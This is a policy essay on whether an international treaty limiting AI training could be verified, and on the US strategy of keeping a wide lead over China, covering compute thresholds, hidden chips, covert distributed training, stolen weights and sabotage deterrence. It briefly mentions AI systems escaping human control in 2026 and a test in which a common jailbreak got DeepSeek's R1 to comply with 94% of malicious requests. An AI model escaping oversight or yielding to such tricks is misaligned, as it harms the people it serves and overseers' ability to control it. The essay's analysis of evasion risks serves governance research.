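An opponent of a treaty can argue that fast catch-up makes a treaty necessary but also, within a few years, impossible to check. If the compute needed to reach a given level kept falling under a treaty, a capability that took a data centre to develop when governments signed would later take a few racks of chips in an ordinary building. More people could also afford to develop it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a training run of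 10²⁴ FLOP at around a million dollars, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about ten million. If the compute requirement fell 20-fold a year, the same result would cost about $25,000 two years later, which a small company or a criminal gang could pay.

People who want a treaty accept much of this. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects limits on compute to become infeasible at some point if algorithmic progress continues unabated, for example once a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. He includes models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. Scher and Thiergart also list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification, although they think governments could probably verify many agreements if they wanted to badly enough.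 Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that governments should prepare soon, though an opponent could conclude from the same evidence that preparing is pointless.

### The falling threshold in chips and weeks

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train on the day governments sign a cap. The table shows how that requirement would fall at three rates researchers have estimated: 3-fold a year, the older figure for pretraining; 20-fold a year, MIRI's forecast for repeating existing results; and 60-fold a year, MIRI's highest estimate.

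The chip counts are in Nvidia H100s, a common unit for comparing AI chips. MIRI's draft treaty counts 16 H100s as performing 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so one H100 running at full speed for 12 weeks performs about 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The last column shows how long the run would take on 16 chips, the largest group the draft would leave unregistered.

| Annual fall | Years after signing | Compute needed (FLOP) | H100s for a 12-week run | Time on 16 H100s |
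|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 10²⁵ | 1,400 | 20 years |
| 3-fold | 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 460 | 6.7 years |
| 3-fold | 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 155 | 2.2 years |
| 20-fold | 1 | 5 × 10²³ | 70 | 1 year |
| 20-fold | 2 | 2.5 × 10²² | 4 | 18 days |
| 60-fold | 1 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 23 | 4 months |
| 60-fold | 2 | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1 | 2 days |

Real training runs reach only part of a chip's full speed, so a cheat might need two or three times as many chips, or two or three times as long. The bottom rows also ignore memory. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which is more than a dozen H100s can hold, so a cheat could use one or four chips only if a much smaller model had the same capability.

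Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability would take. If it took 10²⁶ FLOP at signing, a treaty would reach the same position about two years later at the 3-fold rate, nine months later at the 20-fold rate and seven months later at the 60-fold rate. The rate of decline therefore matters much more than the starting point.

Even the first row would be hard to police by satellite. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site with 1,400 chips would draw about a seventh of that. Inspectors would have to know from the start where the chips were, regardless of how the cost of training changed.

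### Catch-up when the frontier stands still

The 20-fold and 60-fold rates come from years when new models kept appearing, and they include followers' gains from copying them. Under a treaty there would be no new frontier models to copy. In Gan's model of catch-up, copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so the gain from copying shrinks over time.

Both rates also measure how fast the cost of repeating a result falls, whereas a treaty against superintelligence would ban building something nobody has built. A party that cheated could not train on a superintelligent model's answers or copy a method known to work. The cost of getting there first would still fall as methods improved, but the evidence for 60-fold a year is a poor guide to how fast. The old 3-fold estimate may be a better guide, though it covers only pretraining.

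A treaty's purpose therefore affects how long it could last. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, and would keep new models below today's frontier only as a precaution, because nobody knows how far above the frontier the danger begins. Someone worried mainly about job losses might want to stop any model from exceeding today's best. Stopping other countries from reaching today's level would be hardest, because the fastest catch-up estimates are for repeating what others have already done.

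Some progress in methods would continue during a freeze, because people could still have ideas. At the 3-fold rate, the compute needed would fall tenfold in about two years. If limits on research reduced the rate to 1.5-fold a year, that would take nearly six years. Both rates are guesses, because nobody has measured how fast methods improve when the leading companies stop training larger models.

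AI systems that do research could make this reply much weaker. Barnett points out that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress just by running, without any large training run. Limits on the work of human researchers would then achieve much less. A treaty would have a better chance of slowing the fall in costs if the frontier stopped before AI systems could automate research.

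### Lowering the cap and limiting research

A treaty could also change its limits as training became more efficient. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires developers to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and get them approved in advance. People could keep using older models, including ones whose training exceeded the cap, and could train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. The parties could revise these limits. Keep the Future Human, an essay, proposes a similar treaty under which an international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms.

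MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty set the caps far below the frontier, partly to allow for progress before the treaty takes effect, which MIRI imagined would be in one or two years. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the draft would allow. A low cap would rule out some useful models, but it leaves a margin in case a dangerous capability needs less compute than expected.

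Inspectors would also check the methods used in declared runs. MIRI proposes a list of approved techniques, all known before the treaty, and would treat any other technique as evidence of forbidden research. A cheater with a better algorithm would then need hidden chips to test it at scale. But small experiments would fall below the reporting limit, and some new methods might not need a large test.

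MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes its work on more than 20 ways to check limits on research, including international search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering. Protecting whistleblowers would be the easiest to introduce, because it needs no new technology. Barnett adds that a government might struggle to recruit many of the few leading researchers to a secret project without being noticed. He concedes that a state unwilling to open its military data centres might also refuse access to classified research. Such a refusal would be a problem even if the state had no secret programme, because the other side could not confirm this.

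Lowering a cap makes a treaty harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, call the cap level at which an enforcement method stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips.

Monitoring known chips does not depend much on the cap, because inspectors who are unsure what a registered site is doing can have its power cut. Tracking new chips is also fairly robust, because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Finding hidden chips fails first as the cap falls, because small sites look like other buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

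If the parties tracked all new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how large that search would be. Epoch AI had identified sites housing only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it was looking only for large sites. It had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. The rest were in China or with other owners, and between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips had no known owner.

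If inspectors accounted for 99% of those chips, about 200,000 would still be missing. A state that had hidden 10,000 chips as fast as an H100 could perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 12 weeks. That is seven times the requirement in the table's first row, so the state would not have to wait for better algorithms.

The falling threshold therefore mainly increases the threat from small groups, which could not have collected thousands of chips before the treaty. For the United States and China, the greater danger in the first years is an incomplete count of existing chips. MIRI concedes that even its limit of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably, but a state would have to hide a great many clusters of that size before they mattered.

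### Covert distributed training

Distributed training means training one model at several sites that exchange updates over a network. Frontier companies and smaller groups publish research on making it more efficient. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that distributed training could make it easier to arrange compute to escape regulation, and could spread AI capabilities more widely.

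The original definition in MIRI's draft covered groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The draft also forbade linking unregistered groups for a joint training run, but inspectors who found one small group would not necessarily know that it was part of a larger network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) examined whether someone could exploit this. Its author reviewed published experiments and built a simulator to predict the results of distributed training at untried scales.

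The analysis found a real gap, which MIRI closed by also requiring registration above a certain amount of chip memory. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces a cheat to use five times as many sites. A network would then need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI concluded that a cheat would be highly unlikely to keep this secret.

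That conclusion depends on several assumptions. The treaty's members would have to find a very large percentage of existing chips at the start. Some of the technicians would have to be willing and able to report what they had seen, which is less likely in a country that punishes informants severely. The United States and China would also need the right to inspect suspicious sites, including each other's. The simulator would have to accurately predict training at scales well beyond the experiments it was based on.

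Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, is less reassuring about rules without these safeguards. He found that developers could use hardware below the registration limits to train models above every existing or proposed compute threshold. Exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest threshold now in force, would cost them less than $4 billion, which Rahman considers expensive but not prohibitive. He recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting unregistered hardware.

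A government could spend $4 billion on such a project but a criminal gang could not, so distributed training at this scale would be a way for states to hide. Falling compute requirements would let smaller groups take part, and could also make distributed training harder to detect. If the compute needed fell 20-fold in a year and the number of sites fell in proportion, a network of 20,000 sites would shrink to 1,000, and far fewer people would be in a position to reveal it. MIRI's answer to distributed training therefore relies on restricting research as well as counting chips.

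### Detection time and time to advantage

A treaty can work even if cheating is possible, but inspectors must find a breach and governments must respond before the violator gains a decisive advantage. Showing that someone could break a cap therefore doesn't show that they would benefit from it.

In Gan's model, a follower that starts cheating at the beginning of a joint pause needs 12 months to catch the frozen leader. But the follower's stock of compute keeps growing while it complies with the treaty, so it would need only 8.6 months if it started cheating after 12 months, and 5.7 if it started after 24, even though the gap between the two countries' models had not changed. A monitoring system that takes ten months to find a breach would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

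As the time a cheating follower would need to catch up shrinks, governments have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. Gan assumes that each government will pay no more than the treaty is worth to it. In his main example, the two sides stop being willing to pay after 18.9 months, when a cheating follower would need 6.9 months to catch up.

| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which both sides would keep paying |
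|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The treaty never starts |
| The leader takes two months to restart after a breach | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of every six | 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

These dates depend on Gan's illustrative payoffs and are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last. The more useful result is that slower growth in compute gives governments more time, so a treaty that limited the production of new chips would be easier to sustain than one that only limited training.

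The treaty is also more fragile between countries with equal capability, because a secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately. It can work only if a small lead does not matter. In Gan's example, the treaty lasts 12.4 months if a cheat needs the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, but it never starts if six months is enough. This part of the objection holds even if the compute needed for training stops falling.

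Gan's standard of monitoring is also low, since a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating at the start. The most monitoring that either side would pay for raises this chance to about 49%. Cutting a cheat's chance of success to 10% would take about three and a half times that much. A government that believed its survival was at stake would presumably pay more than Gan assumes, but by his figures, deterring cheating takes much less monitoring than preventing it.

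How long cheating would take depends on the country's goal. A country that trained a powerful model on a few dozen hidden chips would have few chips to run it on, so it could not quickly deploy thousands of automated researchers or transform its armed forces. To do either, it would have to collect more chips, which would give inspectors another chance to detect the cheating.

This reply is much weaker if the main fear is losing control of an AI system, or a terrorist using one to make a weapon. A single copy might be enough for either, and the harm might begin as soon as training ended. In the table's fifth row, a cheat with 16 chips could finish training in 18 days, and no inspectors could promise to find 16 chips in that time. Whether inspectors can detect cheating quickly enough therefore depends on which danger the treaty is meant to prevent, as well as on how fast compute requirements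 fall.

### Published and stolen weights

Limits on training don't stop people from using a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If someone published the model's weights, governments would have to monitor small clusters everywhere to prevent its use, which he thinks could become effectively impossible.

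Even if a developer honestly deleted the model, its rivals could not be sure that no copies remained. Developers keep many copies of a model during ordinary training and save it repeatedly. A terabyte of weights is easy to copy, and the developer has better opportunities than any outsider to smuggle a copy out. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. If weights were stolen, other governments might not know that the thief had a copy, so they would not know what to look for.

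MIRI did not think the frontier models of late 2025 were dangerous in the sense its treaty addresses. But a violator could start from a published model and skip most of the training in the table. The draft allows up to 10²³ FLOP of further training, which would take 16 H100s 73 days. Nobody knows how much more capable that much training could make today's open-weight models, and improved methods would increase the gain.

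A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would be easy to check, because anyone can see when weights are published. But thousands of people might have downloaded a model before inspectors found the breach. Governments would therefore have only the time between the first dangerous closed model and the first equivalent open one to agree on a ban. If open-weight developers continued to trail closed ones by as much as they have in recent years, that would be roughly four to eight months, which is likely less than governments would need to negotiate it.

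Barnett sorts the ways governments might lose the ability to restrain AI by how easily they could recover from each. They could recover from a refusal to admit inspectors, or from a technique for fooling monitors, once they knew about it. Chips that had spread too widely would be difficult to get back. He considers it almost impossible to undo algorithmic progress, or the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He also doubts that anyone would recognise the point of no return in advance, since nobody knows how many missing chips would be too many or can tell before training what a model will be able to do.

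### Which agreements survive

Some critics think these problems rule out any deal on the speed of AI. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a response to "Pacing the Frontier", argued that an agreement with China "would be unverifiable by its nature". It said that AI gives off nothing satellites can measure, and that no inspectors could check companies across such a large authoritarian country. It concluded that only the United States would slow down.

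This criticism goes too far, since inspectors could track chips, and the Soviet Union, also large and authoritarian, accepted inspections of its missile sites. The criticism is much stronger against an agreement on the pace of development itself, because inspectors could learn little from counting chips about how quickly a company was improving its models.

Muhammad Amir of Deakin University makes a more careful version of this argument in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. He grants that the serious proposals are for a conditional slowdown among the few countries able to build frontier AI, but he thinks they would fail because each government would have to slow down while a rival might secretly be continuing. He would pursue restraints that benefit a country whatever its rivals do, such as a crisis hotline and a rule that a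 human must authorise any use of lethal force.

A crisis line fits this description well, since neither side gains much by secretly ignoring it. Human control of weapons fits it less well. Amir argues that an army whose systems can escalate without permission endangers itself first. This is persuasive for nuclear weapons, but a drone that waits for a human may lose to one that does not, and nobody can tell from the outside which software a drone is running. Both restraints avoid the objection partly because neither would slow the development of AI, which was the original aim of proposing a treaty.

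Among agreements that limit development, a cap on the largest training runs is the most robust. A 12-week run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 140,000 H100s at full speed, many times more than a site needs for a satellite to spot it. Better methods would not reduce the number of chips needed for a run of that size, but they would let a cheater reach an old capability with less compute. The cap would still stop anyone from combining the newest methods with the most chips, which is how leaders have usually reached new capabilities. It could delay a dangerous capability by a few years if reaching it required a run of that size.

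An attempt to keep other countries permanently below today's frontier would fail. The cost of matching existing models falls fastest, and developers have already published the weights of models not far behind the best.

MIRI's own proposal lies between these cases, because Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades" rather than a few years. At the 3-fold rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls 59,000-fold in ten years, so one H100 could match a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in two days. If limits on research held the rate to 1.2-fold a year, the fall would be only about sixfold, and chip inspections could still work. A halt of that length therefore depends more on the ban on research than on the cap on training, and the research ban is harder to check.

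## Keeping a wide lead instead of signing an agreement

Some people fear what AI could do but think that governments could never verify compliance with a ban on research, or that Beijing would never accept one. Many of them would rather keep the United States so far ahead that it doesn't need China's consent. If that were possible and reasonably safe, the last of the six premises, that an agreement is better than trying to stay far ahead, would be wrong.

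### The case for a wide lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, makes the case most fully. The strategy rests on four claims:

1. The United States and its allies can widen their lead, mainly because they control the supply of advanced chips.
2. A wide lead gives American companies and regulators time for safety work.
3. It stops authoritarian governments from getting the most powerful AI first.
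4. It makes an agreement with China less necessary, or easier to reach on good terms.

In May, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It thought prompt action might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also described two scenarios for 2028.

In the version Anthropic hopes for, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and made distillation much harder. When an American company releases a major new model, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. In the other version, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Chinese state has quickly put them to use, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI services in poorer countries.

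Anthropic fears the second version because repression has always needed large numbers of people to carry it out, and AI may remove that need. It cites the surveillance system in Xinjiang and the Chinese army's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Being first also helps defenders. With early access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

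A lead of this size would delay Chinese capabilities without preventing them. Even in Anthropic's preferred scenario, China gets the equivalent of 2028's best models a year or two later, and much surveillance probably doesn't need the best models. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, also doubts that Chinese AI would spread authoritarian rule abroad. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he compares this fear to the old belief that the internet would make countries democratic. Anthropic's military argument is stronger, because a year's warning of a new kind of cyberattack would be valuable even if the advantage later disappeared.

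### Washington's version

The US government also wants a wide lead, but it talks about winning. The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the AI Race". According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, the plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. David Sacks thought every month counted, and Trump has refused to slow down. In September 2026, Trump attacked Amodei for proposing a slowdown, although, as NDTV noted, both men want to stop China from catching up.

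Technology companies helped spread this message. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. The companies' interest in light regulation is a reason to examine the evidence closely, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

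Anthropic expects a continuing contest, rather than a race with a finish line, over the quality of models, their adoption at home, their sale abroad and each country's political stability during the economic upheaval. A government that thinks the first country to finish will win permanently has little reason to slow down for safety, but one that expects a long contest can give up part of its lead to do so.

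### How far chips could widen the lead

At IFP's rate of three and a quarter months per doubling of compute, a 12-month lead from compute alone would take about 13 times as much compute as the rival has, and a 24-month lead would take about 170 times as much. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry if it tightened its controls, which would give it a lead of about 11 months. The 12-month end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if Chinese developers can no longer copy much, but compute alone would not produce a 24-month lead.

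Anthropic expects the advantage to compound, because more chips will also mean more researchers once AI systems do the research. This may happen, but the American lead has not grown steadily so far.

In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project is more cautious about the next few years and expects China to be three to six months behind through 2028. It estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. But if Beijing put most of China's chips into one project, that project would have about 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American company. That is at most a twofold advantage, or a lead of about three months at IFP's rate.

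China probably cannot make up the difference with its own chips this decade. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that the best Chinese AI chip performed about a third as many operations per second as the best Western one, up from about a tenth in 2018. China's main difficulty is making enough chips. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its leading chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, most of them versions it had weakened to comply with the controls. More than half the chips from SMIC, China's main advanced manufacturer, were defective, compared with a tenth at TSMC. Chinese engineers also complained that Huawei's software crashed often and was poorly documented.

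Anthropic's more recent figures show the same trend. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans that projects Huawei will make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That would double the American advantage in new chips again, though the total stock would take time to change.

IFP estimates that smuggled chips provide about a fifth of China's AI compute and rented chips nearly a quarter. The table starts from a lead of 6.5 months and uses IFP's rates to estimate what the United States would gain by closing each channel completely.

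| Channels closed | Months added by the last one | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.5 |
| Smuggled chips | 1 | 7.5 |
| Smuggled and rented chips | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation | 6.5 | 15.8 |

Closing every channel would put the lead inside Anthropic's range, and halving them all would give a lead of about 11 months. Most of the gain comes from limiting distillation, whose value Lambert and Millidge dispute. If they are right that copying is convenient for Chinese developers but replaceable, tighter controls on today's chips would add only two or three months.

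### Smuggling, rented chips and retaliation

No government is likely to close these channels completely. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. AI Futures Project thinks enforcement is cheap compared with what is at stake. The agency responsible had a budget of about $200 million, and the project thinks a few hundred million dollars more might turn a slight lead that nearly vanishes by 2030 into a strong one that lasts to 2035 and beyond. That is a confident forecast for such a modest sum, and it depends on other governments cooperating.

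Renting is harder to stop because American law traditionally covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres, using chips that nobody could legally sell them in China. The Commerce Department's November rule partly addresses this. Kyle Chan had told NDTV in September that enforcing such limits would mean monitoring data centres across several countries, including Japan, and that success would be "a matter of degrees and effort".

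China can also retaliate. It supplies many of the components in American data centres and the rare earths used in missiles and drones. Under a truce in 2025, Beijing guaranteed supplies of rare earths in return for lower tariffs. It had used the same leverage to block a rule that would have extended US sanctions to many more Chinese companies.

This partly explains why American policy was less strict than its language. By September 2026, the administration had not sanctioned any Chinese company for distillation, and Trump was willing to sell China Nvidia's H200, a chip one step below the best. Chhabra (2025), who was Anthropic's head of national security, had warned a Senate subcommittee against such sales in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor that the United States could control.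 But Beijing avoided buying the H200 to develop its own industry.

Beijing's choice supports one of Ding's objections in ChinAI, that the controls may push China to build an independent supply of advanced chips, which would protect it from future controls. AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if the United States enforces the controls well and extends them to chipmaking equipment. The disagreement is largely about timing. If AI transforms military power by 2028, China will still be short of chips, to the United States' advantage. If that takes until 2040, the controls will have sped up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that makes later controls useless. Ding points out that Amodei was predicting transformative AI for 2026 or 2027 as recently as January 2025, and that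 Anthropic's date is now 2028.

### Copying and theft

American companies have made more progress against distillation than the government has against renting. Anthropic estimates that the data distillers collect has fallen by 90% to 99%, and even a much smaller fall would matter if distillation is worth six months. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that these attacks are illegal and to make it easier for developers to share information about them. A House committee has unanimously passed a bill on the subject.

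Chinese regulators might help, because the resellers who offer access to Claude also send Chinese data abroad. A Shanghai lawyer quoted by NDTV thought this could lead to a crackdown. Anthropic had just accused Moonshot of sending nearly 300,000 requests from Moonshot's users to Claude and presenting the answers as its own.

Blocking the easier ways to catch up makes stealing weights and training methods more attractive. Governments could reduce leaks by moving researchers to a secure military base and taking away their phones, but the AI Futures Project expects many would quit and progress would slow. Katzke and Futerman (2024) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that the original Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union despite extreme security.

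### What has happened to the gap

The United States greatly expanded its chip controls in October 2022. Since then the American lead on Epoch AI's index has averaged seven months and has exceeded a year only once, briefly, in 2024. In late 2026 Ahmed's report put the lead at nine months at most.

Advocates reply that controls should be judged against a world without them. Chhabra asks where the competition would be in that case, and Anthropic cites Chinese executives who say a chip shortage is holding them back. One of them called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". The executives have little reason to exaggerate the success of American policy, so their statements are good evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers down, but not that stricter controls would add a year to the lead.

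Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to holes in controls that otherwise worked. A sceptic can attribute it to followers adapting, and expect them to find another hole when one is closed. Both explanations fit the record up to the summer of 2026, but they imply different results from the rules and defences that followed. If American companies keep distillers out and the new limits on renting hold, Anthropic's explanation implies a lead well above nine months by the end of 2027. A lead still around seven months would be strong evidence against it.

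### Whether a lead buys safety

Anthropic argues that companies in a close race cut corners on safety, and that governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Chinese developers are also less careful by some measures. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results by 2025. When CAISI used a common trick to get round models' safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These tests cover misuse and are weaker evidence of who is better at keeping control of autonomous agents. The best-known escapes of 2026 involved American models.

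Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. He quotes a passage in which Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams to a race sometimes reduces the risk. But that passage is about the number of competitors, not the size of the lead. In the same model, when teams know one another's capabilities, a leader with a bigger lead takes more precautions. The model therefore supports Anthropic on this point, provided the leader values safety and has no other close rival.

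American companies are close rivals of one another, so only a rule that covered them all could let them use a national lead to take time for safety research.

With such a rule, a wide lead would be very useful. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese progress continued unchanged, a 6.5-month lead would last 13 months and a 16-month lead would last 32. Amodei argued in September that democracies could slow down by the size of their lead and no more, so a wider lead would let him support a longer slowdown.

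There is little sign that the US government would use a wide lead this way. Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and treated that as a reason to move faster. In his testimony, Chhabra asked for as large a lead as possible and did not say how large would be enough. The best evidence on the other side is Anthropic's six-week delay, since the company's policy makes a pause depend on being well ahead.

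However, the United States can slow China without speeding up its own AI development. Chip controls and defences against distillation widen the gap without making any American model more dangerous. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin objects to combining "maximum acceleration" with "maximum denial", but someone could support denial without acceleration. AI Futures Project comes close to this position. It would most like the two countries to stop racing and agree on a framework for developing AI responsibly, but it recommends strict chip enforcement to people who care mainly about the arms race.

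### Whether a better model brings power

A lead in AI matters only if a country can turn a better model into power its rivals cannot resist. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds this step missing from Amodei's argument. Different countries may lead in benchmarks, cyber defence, robotics, factories, and the use of AI in schools and hospitals. Even with a better model, someone still has to mine the minerals for drones, build the factories, train the engineers and organise the units that fly them.

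Chhabra's testimony contains some of the best evidence for this objection. China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice as large as America's, and its shipyards have more than 200 times the capacity. In 2024 it added over ten times as much electricity generation as the United States. Chhabra concludes instead that China could make better use of powerful AI once it had it, so the United States must both keep its lead and rebuild its industry. If he is right, a lead in models partly makes up for American weakness elsewhere, but gives the United States little reason to expect to dominate.

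How quickly armies adopt AI is also in dispute. Anthropic wrote that a government could put a new capability such as autonomous targeting into the field "in weeks, not years", and cited the war in Ukraine. Ding, who has studied how technologies spread, found that electrification changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also describes a small team at OpenAI that built a product entirely with code written by AI. For a time its engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, and they had to reorganise their work around supervising agents. Ding expects the same adjustments to take far longer across an army or an economy.

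A reader replied to Ding that he had not taken seriously the possibility that AI might improve very rapidly. The criticism is fair because Ding's historical cases did not involve a technology that could redesign itself or do the work of adapting organisations to it. Bauschard sees a problem on the other side, too, because Amodei warns that advanced AI may escape human control but, when writing about China, assumes that the same systems will obey whichever state builds them.

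The strategy has a problem whichever view is correct. If armies take ten years to absorb AI, a lead of one or two years will end before it changes much. If they take weeks, the lead could be decisive, and a rival would have good reason to fear it.

### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman base their case against racing on that fear. They start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race, and ask what else follows. The first is that artificial superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are well informed and care above all about survival. They argue that the advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence arrived suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains, and if it could defeat nuclear deterrence.

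A Chinese government that believed this would regard an American project as a threat to its existence. It might decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, by hacking or with conventional weapons, was less dangerous than letting the project finish. The United States would avoid this risk in only three cases. China might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely for something so large. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

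Better security does not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps pace and the lead is worth little. A successful wide-lead strategy prevents that theft, which leaves China with no way to keep up and more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman see two more dangers in the same assumptions. If progress were fast enough to leave every rival behind, there would be little time to develop ways of controlling the system. And the few people in charge of a weapon that could defeat China could use it against their own country's courts and legislature, so an American victory might not preserve the democracy it was meant to protect.

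Other writers think Taiwan is the most likely place for a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which suggested that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI. An overwhelming lead could look to China "like a closing window". A war over Taiwan could also destroy the factories that make nearly all the chips the American lead depends on.

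Supporters of a wide lead can answer that this criticism applies only to people who expect a sudden and total victory. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological advantage, and Anthropic says there is no finish line. But Anthropic also expects AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center", hopes for an advantage overwhelming enough to deter aggression, and says the present opportunity will not last long. A Chinese official would have trouble telling whether these statements describe a race to superintelligence or the pursuit of a general advantage.

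Another answer is that states might rationally race anyway. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, so its choice depends on how well inspectors could detect a secret project.

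Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, because it would look very different and would not be part of the ordinary economy. This is the weakest step in their argument, because companies use the same chips, and increasingly the same models, for research and for serving customers.

They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, their name for the stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. In the stag hunt based on Gan's example, the threshold is two in three. Both sets of payoffs are illustrative.

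### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the great powers would not let one another win. Schmidt had opposed the 2023 pause because it would help China, and Wang had paid for the advertisement about the AI war. The three expect a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence to sabotage the project, first by covertly corrupting its training runs, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres. They call this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each side would hold back from the most dangerous work because it expected the other to wreck it.

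*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual sabotage might be the default if governments do nothing else, and cites past sabotage of nuclear programmes in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. This would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and disrupt it. Securing American laboratories against Chinese spies and hackers would make both harder for China.

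David Abecassis examined the proposal in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that gives his own views and not necessarily the institute's. He considers three problems especially serious:

- **Red lines.** Hendrycks suggested a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research as the point at which rivals should intervene. Abecassis thinks this is too late, since superintelligence might follow quickly, and too vague, since automation increases a little with each model. A foreign government would also find it very hard to observe.
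- **Weak effects.** A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both down and stopped neither.
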